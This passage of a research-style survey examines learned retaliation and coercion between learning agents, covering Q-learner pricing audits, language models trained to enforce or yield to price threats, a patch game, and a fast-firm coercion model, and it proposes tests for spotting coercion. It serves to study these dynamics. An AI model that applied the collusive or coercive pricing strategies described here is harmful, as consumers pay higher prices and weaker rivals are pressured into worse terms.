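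Learning-aware agents can instead end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned to extort naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma and trained them against each other, and both became cooperative. They attribute this to the extortion strategy, which rewards a partner for cooperating more, so each extorter pushes the other towards cooperation.

Naive learners were essential to this. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, but a group of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Learning-aware agents change their policies only after many episodes, so they cannot observe one another learning as they can a naive learner. M-FOS also cooperated with copies of itself, averaging −1.01, after training that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with copies.

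Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when each anticipated only a few of the other's learning steps. When they anticipated many steps, each tried to extort the other and both did badly.

In all these cases, each agent could withhold something the other wanted. In the patch game, Weak has much less to bargain with. It can refuse to yield, but it cannot penalise Strong, and sharing the patch more evenly would not increase the total of 4 units. The results for two equally capable shapers therefore give little reason to expect that Strong would stop coercing Weak just because Weak became learning-aware too.

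## Testing whether learned retaliation is a real threat

Researchers have tested learned retaliation most closely in pricing games. In these games, two firms sell similar products and each sets a price in every round. Each firm can penalise the other by undercutting its price and taking its customers. The firms are equally capable, so any threat is mutual, unlike the one-sided penalty in the patch game.

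Both firms earn more if both keep their prices high, but either could gain for a while by undercutting. A firm may keep its price high because it has learned that a cut provokes retaliation, in which case it is yielding to a threat, or because it never discovered that a cut would be profitable. The prices look the same in both cases. To help tell them apart, an experimenter can run a *deviation test*, which forces one firm off its usual price to see how the other responds and whether the deviation was profitable.

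### The forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known deviation test. In its market, each unit costs 1 to supply, and each of two firms chooses among 15 prices. If both firms cared only about the current round, they would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93.

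The firms were Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.95. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible states. The firms explored less over time, and learning counted as complete once neither firm's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds. Across 1,000 pairs, the average profit was 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

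Either firm can raise its immediate profit by undercutting these prices. If both firms charge 1.78, the demand formula gives each a profit of about 0.32 per round. If one cuts its price to 1.60, its profit rises to about 0.36 and its rival's falls to about 0.22. If the rival never reacted, the firm that cut its price could earn roughly 10 per cent more in every round.

Calvano and colleagues forced one agent to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Its rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the first agent returned to its own in the next round. The rival responded by lowering its price, to about 1.54 in pairs that had settled on 1.78. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut typically lowered the first agent's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95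 per cent of cases. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish deviations and then resume cooperating.

They also checked what happened when retaliation was impossible or could not matter. Agents without memory could not react to a price cut, and their profits stayed only slightly above the competitive level. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. This is good evidence that the ability to react helps these agents reach high prices, but it isn't conclusive, because other researchers have obtained high prices from learning algorithms that had no way to punish.

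Newer learning methods do not always produce punishments strong enough to deter deviation. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studied agents that can set any price instead of choosing from a short list. Their learned punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations.

### What else provokes the response

In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published an audit of this evidence. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market, then switched off learning and exploration before testing them. Their *collusion index* is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, and the pairs averaged 0.67.

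The original pattern replicated. After a forced cut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs. In 1,006 pairs, both prices returned to their earlier level or repeating cycle after an average of 4.7 rounds.

The researchers then forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. This benefits the rival, which picks up customers, so a rule that exists only to deter undercutting would not penalize it. But in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51. Epivent and Lambin (2024) had already reported such price wars after price rises.

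The result rules out the simplest interpretation, that the agents punish undercutting specifically, but they could still be using a threat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a trigger strategy may react to any departure from the usual prices, including a harmless one. Such a strategy would deter undercutting, but it would also deter a firm from trying a higher price.

They next tested the return to high prices. Once the policies are fixed, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so the prices must eventually settle or repeat. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same final prices or the same cycle. Prices in these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance, so their recovery after a price cut is not evidence that the agents had forgiven a cheater.

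For comparison, the researchers filled the agents' tables with random values and ran the same test. Prices returned to their earlier level in 70 per cent of trials and took 14 rounds, compared with 99 per cent and 5 rounds for trained pairs. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but a similar return often happens without it.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated a mechanical explanation and argued against it. After a small forced price cut, both agents dropped their prices well below the cut before recovering, which a system that simply drifts back to its resting point shouldn't do. But a table of 225 states can lead prices back indirectly. In one pair of agents that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, prices moved towards the low end first from every starting point, then climbed. The overshoot could be part of that route, whatever had disturbed the prices.

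I think the random-table comparison is stronger evidence about the recovery than about the threat. The rival's initial price drop makes undercutting unprofitable, and having a single destination does not explain that drop.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested how the agents respond to a threat of punishment. They paired each agent with a scripted grim trigger, which never forgives an undercut, and started play at a high price so that the opponent was not already punishing. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds and never went back to cooperating. An agent that held its price high with its training partner had therefore usually not learned to avoid punishment in general.

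A table of 225 entries is large enough to hold a proper punishment rule. The researchers showed this by writing two such rules by hand in the same format. Under one, the agent punished its opponent for as long as the opponent undercut it. Under the other, it punished forever.

### Pairing agents with strangers

All the tests with forced price changes used agents that had learned together. In a *stranger test*, the experimenter switches learning off and pairs an agent with a partner from a separate training run. If each agent has its own strategy of charging a high price and retaliating against cuts, the two should still keep prices high.

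Agents mostly stopped colluding when they were matched with partners from other pairs. Over 2,000 random pairings, the collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, a loss of 80 per cent. It fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same high price, so a mismatch in prices does not explain the drop. The agents lacked a shared way of getting back to that price.

Calvano and colleagues had also swapped the agents' partners, but with learning switched on. Profit gains fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Changing partners may therefore disrupt high prices only for a while if the agents keep learning.

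The stranger test rules out a general strategy that works on anyone, but it doesn't rule out a threat within the original pair, because a real threat can depend on a partner that behaves in a familiar way. Such a penaliser would have much less power in a changing population, where it would have to establish its threat again with each new target.

### The best deviation

A forced one-round cut is only one of many deviations a firm could try. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the usual calculation and found the cut unprofitable in 946 of 1,024 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average, the deviator gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

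They then looked for the best deviation. Because the partner's policy is fixed, dynamic programming can find it exactly, by working out the best price in each of the 225 states given everything that will follow. The deviating agent can keep undercutting, wait out the response or time its cuts to suit the partner's reactions. The best deviation raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already using a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

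A policy in the patch game shows how both results can be true. Suppose Strong penalises a Take only if Weak yielded in the previous round. If Weak takes once and then returns to yielding, it gets 0 instead of 1 for that round. But if it keeps taking, it gets 0 once and 3 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, yielding forever is worth 20 units and taking forever is worth 57. An experimenter who forced only one Take would conclude that Strong's threat works.

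The 17.5 per cent figure seems to conflict with Calvano and colleagues' finding that, along their usual path, both agents were playing a best response in about half of the pairs. The average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2 per cent. Calvano and colleagues describe this as a comparison with the best response to the rival's policy, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the procedure measures how much an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its old policy.

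If they are right, the figures are compatible, because the 0.2 per cent covers only the states that the agents reach in normal play. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8 per cent over all 225 states, and an agent that leaves the usual path can gain by improving its choices repeatedly. At a discount factor of 0.95, an improvement worth 0.9 per cent of the agent's total at every step adds up to about 18 per cent.

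Part of the gap also comes from training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained most pairs for a fixed 2 million steps, but trained five more until the pairs met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule. In those five pairs, the best deviation gained 10.4 per cent.

These gains assume that the deviator knows its partner's whole policy and that the partner never changes it. A real learner has neither advantage. The test still shows that the retaliation does not make high prices the best choice. The agents keep their prices high at least partly because they stopped exploring before they found a better policy.

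In some settings, Q-learners can learn a simpler and more recognisable rule. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), a Q-learner charges the monopoly price if both firms did so in the previous round. If its competitor deviates, it charges the competitive price for one round. Q-learning therefore does not always produce the failures that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

### Comparing copies of the same market

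Tran and Yu published a second audit in October 2026, which also covers language models. They copy a running market, including each agent's history, and make one firm deviate for one round in the copy only. For example, suppose both firms charge 1.81 in the original and one cuts to 1.63 in the copy. If the other firm then charges 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.

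Language models choose their answers partly at random, so the answers in two copies could differ even if nobody deviated. To prevent this, Tran and Yu gave both copies the same random seeds, the numbers that fix these random choices. They tested whether this worked by running copies without a deviation. For models on their own server, the copies agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of answers.

Lowering a price after a rival does is not always punishment, however, because a firm that cares only about the current round would also do so. In this market, its best response is a cut 0.29 to 0.44 times as large as the rival's. Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than this and the rival's deviation was unprofitable.

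They also used placebos and positive controls. The placebos were agents that later retaliation could not deter, such as learners that gave no weight to future profits, so any high prices among them must have another cause. The positive controls were agents that should punish, which show whether the test can detect punishment. One was a language model instructed to hold the monopoly price and to answer a price cut with one round at the competitive price. Its response was 1.72 times the size of the cut.

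Forward-looking Q-learners responded to a cut by 1.3 times its size, and the cut lost money. Q-learners that ignored the future showed no clear response. Tran and Yu concluded that the forward-looking Q-learners punish cuts.

The ratio of 1.3 depends on the size of the forced cut. In Calvano and colleagues' pairs that charged 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. The rival's cut was therefore about 1.3 times as large as a forced cut to 1.60, but about 6 times as large as a forced cut to 1.74.

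### Language models that yield and language models that enforce

Tran and Yu also trained small language models with a policy-gradient method. Models trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed markup to their costs regardless of what the other firm did. Tran and Yu then trained the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two scripted rivals.

One rival played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last price, and models that trained against it learned to be deterred. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both copies charged 2.00, twice their cost and slightly above the monopoly price. When one cut its price by 10 per cent, the other did not respond, and the cut was profitable. This happened in all three training runs. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model had never needed to respond to a price cut in training. Each copy was in effect yielding to a threat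 that its new partner did not make, like the target of a stale threat.

The other rival was a cheater that charged the monopoly price in about half of the rounds and cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in the rest. A sufficiently deep price war would stop it from cheating for ten rounds. Waging such wars would have earned the models more than any alternative, but they did not learn to. In each run, the model tried a war in only 5 to 23 of about 40,000 responses to cheating. It learned instead to match the cheater's price, which was immediately profitable because the cheater went back to the monopoly price anyway.

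When the model met a copy of itself, both copies charged twice their cost and fully matched a 10 per cent price cut in seven of nine runs. In four of those seven, matching worked as a penalty because it made the cut unprofitable. In the other three, the copies took turns charging the lower price, so the deviator was often the cheaper firm and gained from the cut. In the remaining two of the nine runs, the copies pushed each other's prices down to cost or lower.

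Even in the four runs where the agents enforced high prices, enforcement was weak, and in two of them it succeeded only narrowly. In the first run, price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable, while a 20 per cent cut lost much more than a 10 per cent cut.

Two other results make this response a better candidate for a threat than the Q-learners' response, despite its weakness. In the two runs where Tran and Yu forced a price rise, the other copy raised its price too, so it did not penalise a harmless change. The response also worked against a model it had not trained with. When a model trained against the cheater met one trained against tit-for-tat, both charged twice their cost, and the prices alone did not show which model was enforcing them. When the tit-for-tat-trained model cut its price, the cheater-trained model matched the cut, which made it unprofitable. The tit-for-tat-trained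 model ignored a cut by the cheater-trained model, so that cut was profitable.

Tran and Yu also made the price war easier to discover. They replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a cheat with a price war, and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. It learned to wage wars in all four runs, but in three runs only in situations like those in training. In one run, a 20 per cent cut from the monopoly price set off a war that lost the deviator about four rounds' worth of competitive profit. When the starting price was twice the cost, the same cut lost it less than one round's worth. Testing only one deviation can therefore miss a threat that exists only in some states, or make the threat seem to exist in more states than it does.

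### Why the two audits disagree about Q-learners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find no punishment mechanism in Q-learners, whereas Tran and Yu say that Q-learners punish. Their measurements largely agree. In both audits, after one learner is forced to cut its price, its rival cuts its own, and a one-round cut usually loses money. Tran and Yu also tested a price rise and found that Q-learners responded with a price cut 1.26 times the size of the rise.

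The two pairs of researchers disagree mostly because they set different requirements. For Tran and Yu, a rule can enforce high prices if its response to a deviation makes that deviation unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require a rule that upholds a particular pattern of prices and makes every departure from it unprofitable. They also tested a wider range of deviations. Tran and Yu forced Q-learners to deviate for only one round at a time, so they could not have found a profitable deviation that lasts longer.

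The Q-learners' threat to respond to a one-round cut is credible in the sense used here, at least with a familiar partner and with learning switched off. The same response would not stop a target that knew how to exploit it. It is therefore more useful to report which deviations their response deters than to say that Q-learners "punish" or "do not punish".

### Retaliation in a trading game

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, ran a similar test outside pricing. Two agents each have to sell 100 units of the same asset within ten steps. Every sale pushes down the price for both, so each does better if the other does not rush. The agents can see the price history but not each other's trades. The researchers trained ten pairs with a policy-gradient method, and in all ten, both agents sold on better terms than in the competitive equilibrium.

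Koulouris and Campajola looked for a worthwhile deviation by replacing one agent with a script that followed the average learned selling schedule and never reacted. They trained a new agent against this script, and it found a more profitable schedule. They then forced one agent in each of the original pairs to make the first trade from that schedule, after which it returned to its own policy.

The other agent responded by selling more in steps 2 to 5, which lowered the price while the deviator still had units to sell. The researchers compared this with a case where the other agent kept to its usual schedule. In all 10,000 comparisons, the deviator lost more from the response than it gained by deviating. These comparisons came from only ten trained pairs in a market with almost no random price movement, so they are closer to ten observations than to 10,000.

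The punishing agent earned about as much by retaliating as it would have by not reacting. But the researchers found other selling schedules that would have earned it more and hurt the deviator less. Because it gave up some profit, its response looks less like ordinary self-defence. An agent free to reconsider after the deviation would choose a more profitable schedule, so the threat would not be subgame perfect. The trained agent carried out the threat anyway because its policy was fixed.

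This is good evidence that the response deters one particular deviation. But Koulouris and Campajola found their profitable schedule by training against a script that could not retaliate, and they tested only its first trade. Training a schedule against the reacting agent might still produce a profit, as training against the Q-learners did in the pricing game.

### A test procedure for any penaliser

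The same methods can test any penaliser, including one that can penalise others without facing retaliation. Some possible policies for Strong in the patch game show how each test catches a different kind of false threat.

| Strong's policy | Responds to a Take? | Spares a Yield? | Best deviation fails? | Works on a new Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never penalise | No | Yes | No | No |
| Always penalise | Yes | No | No | No |
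| Penalise a Take only after a Yield | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Penalise Takes by its training partner only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalise every Take and no Yield | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first step is to check whether Strong responds at all. The experimenter switches off learning, copies the game with the same random seeds, and, in one copy, forces Weak to take. The experimenter should ideally repeat this from several starting points and, in games with more than two actions, with deviations of several sizes. Strong's response should also be larger than that of a placebo agent that gives no weight to the future.

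Next, the experimenter checks whether the response is selective, by forcing Weak to do something unusual but harmless. In the patch game, this means comparing how often Strong penalises a Take with how often it penalises a Yield. Let these probabilities be $a$ and $b$. Weak expects $3 - 3a$ from taking and $1 - 3b$ from yielding, so it does better by yielding only when

$$a - b > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

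If Strong penalises 90 per cent of Takes and 30 per cent of Yields, the two rates differ by only 0.6. Weak's expected payoff is then 0.3 from taking and 0.1 from yielding, so it takes, even though Strong punishes nearly every Take.

The third step is to look for Weak's best deviation. In a small game, the experimenter can freeze Strong's policy and calculate Weak's best response exactly. In a larger game, the experimenter can instead train a new Weak against the frozen Strong, with plenty of exploration. If the new Weak earns more by taking than by yielding, the threat does not hold. Failing to find such a gain is weaker evidence that the threat does hold, because the training may have missed a profitable plan.

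Finally, the experimenter pairs Strong with targets from other training runs and forces them to take. The test should measure Strong's response, because a new Weak may yield out of habits it learned with a different opponent. The experimenter should then switch Strong's learning back on and repeat the forced Takes, because Strong may retaliate at first but learn to stop, as in the earlier example of a Strong that ignored future rewards.

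## Unequal speed, commitment and power to punish

Many pairs of agents would fall between the evenly matched firms in the pricing games and the one-sided pair in the patch game, with one agent able to do more damage, detect more or react sooner than the other. *Capability asymmetry* is the difference in what agents can do to one another. It has at least six parts, which an experimenter can measure separately.

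| Part | How to measure it | In the patch game |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the penalty | Reward the target loses per penalty | 3 units |
| Cost of imposing it | Reward the penaliser loses per penalty | 0.5 units |
| Reach | Share of disputed acts the penaliser can catch | All |
| Speed of reaction | How soon the penalty follows the act | Same round |
| Ability to commit | Chance that the penaliser's rule is still fixed when it is needed | None, unless the policy is frozen |
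| Target's exit and retaliation | What the target gets by leaving, and what it can take back | Nothing |

An agent's power to punish can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The fining beam in Harvest takes 50 units from the target for each unit it takes from the agent that fires it, while Strong's penalty takes only 6. But the beam can miss, and every agent in Harvest can fire back.

Learning quickly is different from reacting quickly, and it can be a disadvantage. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) analyses firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. An algorithm that learns too fast undercuts its rival early, which drives the rival's price down sooner, and the firms lose profits they would have earned while prices fell to the competitive level. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of extortion, the slower learner also had the advantage.

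### Three changes to the patch game

Suppose Strong catches only a share $r$ of Takes, and each penalty removes $L$ units from Weak. By the earlier calculation, Weak yields only while $rL > 2$. Raising the penalty from 3 to 30 units lets Strong miss 93 per cent of Takes, instead of just under a third, and still make Weak yield.

A large penalty also affects a simple learner for longer. With a learning rate of 0.5, one penalty of 30 lowers Weak's estimate for Take from 3 to −12. Weak then needs three unpenalised Takes in a row before it prefers taking again, compared with one after penalties of 3.

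Strong's own loss from penalising Weak matters less if Strong is patient. In the repeated game worked through earlier, Strong gains overall by penalising as long as this loss is below $2\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is 2 units at a discount factor of 0.5 and 18 units at 0.9. If Weak could respond to a penalty by taking $h$ units from Strong, the loss would rise to $0.5 + h$. If Weak also knew Strong's payoffs and could credibly threaten this retaliation, it would stop yielding to an impatient Strong (discount factor 0.5) once $h$ exceeded 1.5, and to a patient one (0.9) once $h$ exceeded 17.5.

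Suppose Weak can leave for another patch worth $E$ units. If $E$ is below 1, Weak stays and yields. If $E$ is between 1 and 3, Weak leaves, which reduces its loss from Strong's threat from 2 to $3 - E$, but the threat still coerces it into giving up a patch it would otherwise have taken. The threat stops mattering once $E$ reaches 3. If Strong only wants the food, it may not mind Weak leaving, but it will if it needs Weak to do some work.

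### A fast firm and a slow rival

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) examines speed and commitment together in a model of two firms that sell similar products. The slow firm can change its price only at the start of each period. The fast firm sets a price at the same time, but can change it after seeing its rival's. This second price applies for the last fraction $\alpha$ of the period. Here $\alpha$ measures speed, not a learning rate. If the fast firm can update its price every 15 minutes and the slow firm every hour, $\alpha$ is 3/4. At $\alpha = 0$ the fast firm has no advantage, and at $\alpha = 1$ it reacts instantly.

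The fast firm's algorithm consists of an opening price and a rule for replying to the rival. In each period, the firm is unable to reprogram it with some probability. This probability times the firm's discount factor is a measure of commitment, $\kappa$. When the firm chooses its algorithm, it gives profits in later periods $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$ times the weight of current profit. This ratio is 1 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and 9 at $\kappa = 0.9$.

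The slow firm knows the rule but maximises only its profit in the current period. This excludes ordinary collusion, because a later price war cannot deter a firm that ignores the future. Any pressure on the slow firm has to take effect before the period ends.

In a *coercive equilibrium*, the fast firm chooses target prices $p_F^*$ for itself and $p_S^*$ for the slow firm. It picks the pair that maximises its own discounted profit, subject to the slow firm having no better price than $p_S^*$.

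Let $\pi_S(p_S, p_F)$ be the slow firm's profit over a full period. If it charges its target price, the fast firm keeps to its own target and the slow firm earns $\pi_S(p_S^*, p_F^*)$. If it charges some other price $p$, the fast firm's price stays at $p_F^*$ for the first $1-\alpha$ of the period. It then changes to $R(p)$, the fast firm's most profitable price against $p$. The slow firm therefore complies if, for every $p$,

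$$\pi_S(p_S^*, p_F^*) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\pi_S(p, p_F^*) + \alpha\,\pi_S(p, R(p)).$$

The left side is what the slower firm earns by complying. The right side is what it earns by defying the fast firm, before and after the fast firm replies. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to earnings after the reply, which makes defiance less attractive.

### A worked example

In Brown and MacKay's numerical example, production costs nothing, and each firm sells

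$$1 - 0.75 \times \text{its own price} + 0.5 \times \text{the other firm's price}.$$

Under ordinary competition, both firms charge 1 and earn 0.75. If they colluded to maximise their joint profit, both would charge 2 and earn 1.

Now suppose the fast firm reacts instantly and has almost perfect commitment, a case that Brown and MacKay call *maximal coercion*. If the slow firm charges some price $p$ other than its target, the fast firm immediately charges $(2+p)/3$. The slow firm then earns

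$$p\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2+p}{3}\right) = \tfrac{4}{3}p - \tfrac{7}{12}p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 8/7$, or about 1.14, where the slow firm earns 0.76. The fast firm must therefore leave it with at least 0.76. Among the price pairs that do so, the fast firm earns the most when it charges 1.93 and the slow firm charges 2.15. The fast firm then sells about 0.63 units and earns 1.21, while the slow firm sells about 0.35 units and earns 0.76.

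| Fast firm's advantage | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

Speed or commitment alone raises prices only slightly, and commitment alone helps the slow firm more than the fast one. With commitment but without its speed advantage, the fast firm can keep its price high but cannot respond when its rival undercuts it.

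The fast firm's threat comes from its speed. If it had to keep its price at 1.93 for the whole period, the slow firm could cut its own price to 1.31 and earn 1.29. When the fast firm can reply instantly, the same cut earns the slow firm only 0.75.

Commitment stops the fast firm from undercutting a rival that has complied. Without it, once the slow firm charged 2.15, the fast firm could earn more than 1.4 by cutting its own price to 1.38. A slow firm that expected this would not charge 2.15. The patch game had the same problem when penalties benefited Strong. The threat is credible even without commitment, because the reply is already the fast firm's most profitable response to a price cut.

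At the collusive prices, each firm earns 1, but the fast firm can earn more because the slow firm will comply for 0.76. The fast firm lowers its own price slightly and makes the slow firm charge more than 2, which shifts customers to the fast firm. The firms' joint profit falls from 2 to 1.97, and consumers are worse off than under collusion.

With nearly full commitment, the fast firm earns more than 1 once $\alpha$ exceeds roughly 0.5, so it can benefit even without instant reactions. But it has to moderate its demands. At $\alpha = 3/4$, the slow firm could earn 0.89 by charging about 1.19 instead of the target of 2.15, so the fast firm would have to offer it better terms. The fast firm can push its rival's price beyond the collusive level only when $\alpha$ is above roughly 0.8. When $\alpha$ is below about 0.4, the slow firm earns more than the fast one.

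Whether this is coercion depends on the baseline, as it did with fines for over-harvesting. Compared with a baseline in which the fast firm keeps its price at 1.93, its ability to react removes most of what the slow firm could gain by undercutting, so the slow firm is yielding to a threat. If the baseline is instead a market in which the fast firm never had its advantages, the slow firm would have earned 0.75, slightly less than it earns under maximal coercion. An experimenter who used this second baseline and compared only the firms' profits would find that neither firm had lost, and would miss that customers pay for the fast firm's gain.

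### A rival that sees only its own profits

The slow firm in this example has to understand the fast firm's rule. Brown and MacKay also consider a slow firm that observes only its own prices and profits and may not know that it has a competitor. This firm compares its last two periods, then raises its price if the higher price earned more and lowers it otherwise. It changes its price by a step size $\lambda$ times the estimated slope, the change in profit divided by the change in price. This is a simple form of *gradient learning*. When two such firms set prices simultaneously, they end up at the competitive price.

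Against this learner, the fast firm charges a fixed fraction of the slow firm's price. With instant reactions, the best fraction in the numerical example is 12/13. Suppose the slow firm tries prices of 1.00 and then 1.20. The fast firm replies with 0.92 and then 1.11, and the slow firm's profit rises from 0.71 to 0.78. Its estimated slope is about 0.37, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ it raises its price by another 0.07. It keeps raising its price until it reaches 1.73, where its profit peaks at 0.87. The fast firm then charges 1.60 and earns 1.07.

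If the fast firm had kept its price at 1.60, the slow firm would have earned more by cutting its own price to 1.20. The slow firm never discovers this, because the fast firm cuts its price whenever the slow firm does. From its profits, the slow firm accurately learns what each price earns under the fast firm's rule, but not why.

Brown and MacKay prove that this learner reaches the fast firm's target from any starting prices if demand is linear and the steps are small enough. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.7$, this took about 20 periods. For every speed they tried, some step size brought prices to the target in fewer than 10 periods on average, while Q-learners can need tens of thousands of rounds. Random changes in demand made individual price paths noisier, but average prices still converged.

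The slow firm is a naive learner in the sense used earlier, and the fast firm exploits this by changing which actions are rewarding for the slow firm. Unlike the opponents that M-FOS exploited, the slow firm ends up better off than it would have been under competition. The fast firm leads it to the target with one fixed rule, which is never adjusted in response to the slow firm's progress.

### What a platform would choose

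An online marketplace can decide how often sellers may change their prices and how often they may replace their pricing rules, which in effect sets $\alpha$ and the degree of commitment. Brown and MacKay ask what a marketplace would choose if it cared about sellers' profits and gave some weight to consumers.

If the platform weights consumers at least as heavily as profits, it gives neither seller an advantage. If it weights consumers half as heavily, it chooses $\alpha = 0.23$ and a 71 per cent chance that the fast seller stays committed in each period. If it gives consumers no weight, it chooses full commitment and an $\alpha$ of about 0.8. It avoids maximal coercion because that would lower the sellers' joint profit.

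A platform that also sells its own products, and cares only about those sales, gives itself full speed and full commitment. If it also gives consumers half as much weight as its own profit, it chooses full speed but a commitment of only about 5 per cent. A platform that wanted to help the slow seller would give the fast one plenty of commitment but little speed. Whoever runs a shared environment can therefore create coercive power by deciding which agents may react to which others, without telling any of them what to do.

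### Which assumptions matter

The coercive equilibrium still exists if the slow firm values future profits instead of being short-sighted, but other equilibria, including ordinary collusion, may then exist too. Even with ten slow rivals instead of one, prices under maximal coercion are 18 per cent above the competitive level.

How the fast firm responds to its rival matters more. If it answers defiance by setting its price to zero, it can push prices even higher. If it just matches its rival's price instantly, both firms charge the collusive price at any level of commitment, and the fast firm earns 1 instead of 1.21.

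The conclusion depends mostly on two other assumptions. The first is that only one firm has the speed advantage. Brown and MacKay raise the possibility of an arms race to react faster, and a slow firm that caught up would no longer have to accept the fast firm's terms. The second is that the fast firm can stick to its rule. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that deploying a pricing algorithm is itself a form of commitment, which can keep prices high even when the algorithm encodes no threat. Brown and MacKay's commitment-only case is a mild example, since the fast firm raises prices there without being able to react.

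Brown and MacKay also calculate the fast firm's best rule from the demand formula instead of having the firm learn it. Their results show what a fast agent could gain, but not that it would find the rule by trial and error. A learning agent would face the credit-assignment problem again, at least if its rival took several periods to respond.

Firms in real markets differ widely in how quickly they change prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay's earlier paper, documents online retailers whose pricing technology updates prices anywhere from once a week to several times an hour. Brown and MacKay also cite two studies of petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found that prices in Germany rose when stations adopted pricing algorithms, and Byrne and colleagues found that differences in pricing frequency raise prices. Both findings fit the model, but neither study separates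 the effect of a coercive rule from other reasons why algorithms might raise prices. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) discusses the US Federal Trade Commission's more direct allegation that Amazon manipulated rivals' pricing algorithms into raising prices.

### Power as the greatest credible threat

The 2026 *Competing Powers* model combines the parts of capability asymmetry into one measure of a principal's power, the greatest loss it can credibly threaten to impose. A principal is a party that wants something from another.

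In the one-round patch game, Strong's power is zero on this measure because Strong would not carry out the penalty. In the repeated version, its power is 3 units if its discount factor is above 0.2. Weak loses only 2 units by yielding, so it yields. The measure can also include exit. If Weak can leave for a patch worth 2, it can lose at most 1 unit by defying Strong, which is not enough to make it yield.

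When several principals make demands, each one's own power no longer determines what it can get. Suppose two penalisers both want Weak to yield, and each can take 1.5 units from it. Neither threat would work alone, but together they can take 3 units, so Weak yields. Suppose instead that a second penaliser wants Weak to take the patch and threatens to penalise it for yielding. Any penalty above 1 unit is enough to defeat Strong's threat. Weak then takes the patch, but it suffers Strong's penalty and ends up with 0, whereas it got 1 by yielding when it faced Strong alone.

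The second principal could also have offered Weak a payment. Any payment above 1 unit would make Weak take the patch and leave it better off than yielding to Strong. Competition between principals can therefore help or hurt a target, depending on whether they compete with payments or threats. *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks* (Meyer and Wesseler, 2025) models two rival powers that use both payments and threats to influence third countries. Using Cold War data, it finds that both create political alignment but are expensive.

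To apply the measure to learning agents, an experimenter could freeze Strong's policy and gradually increase the reward Weak loses by yielding, training a new Weak each time. The largest loss at which Weak still yields would estimate the power of the policy Strong has learned. Strong might be capable of a more powerful policy that it never discovered, so this estimate is a lower bound on the power Strong could have. The estimate would also leave out stale threats, because a new Weak has no history with Strong.

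A bigger difficulty is that a target may not be able to learn about the greatest threat. Under maximal coercion, the slow firm earns 0.76 if it charges exactly 2.15, but only about 0.18 at 2.14, because the fast firm punishes any other price. A slow firm that understands the rule goes straight to 2.15. A gradient learner that starts near the competitive price climbs to 1.14 and stays there because its profits fall on either side. The fast firm then earns 0.82, less than the 1.07 it would get from the gentler straight-line rule. Power over a learner therefore depends on both how much the penaliser can take away and whether small steps towards compliance raise the learner's rewards.

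## Measuring coercion in a trained population

Forcing an agent to deviate works well when an experimenter already suspects coercion between a particular pair of agents. After training a whole population, experimenters usually start with a few summary scores, such as total reward. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that these scores can hide coercion.

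In the paper's foraging environment, one agent, the "Tyrant", can unilaterally penalise its peers. The population earns high rewards and scores nearly the same as a symmetric baseline on standard metrics. A *coercion index*, which tracks how peers yield to credible threats, distinguishes the two. The paper describes the difference in Habermas's terms, but the measurement problem doesn't depend on them.

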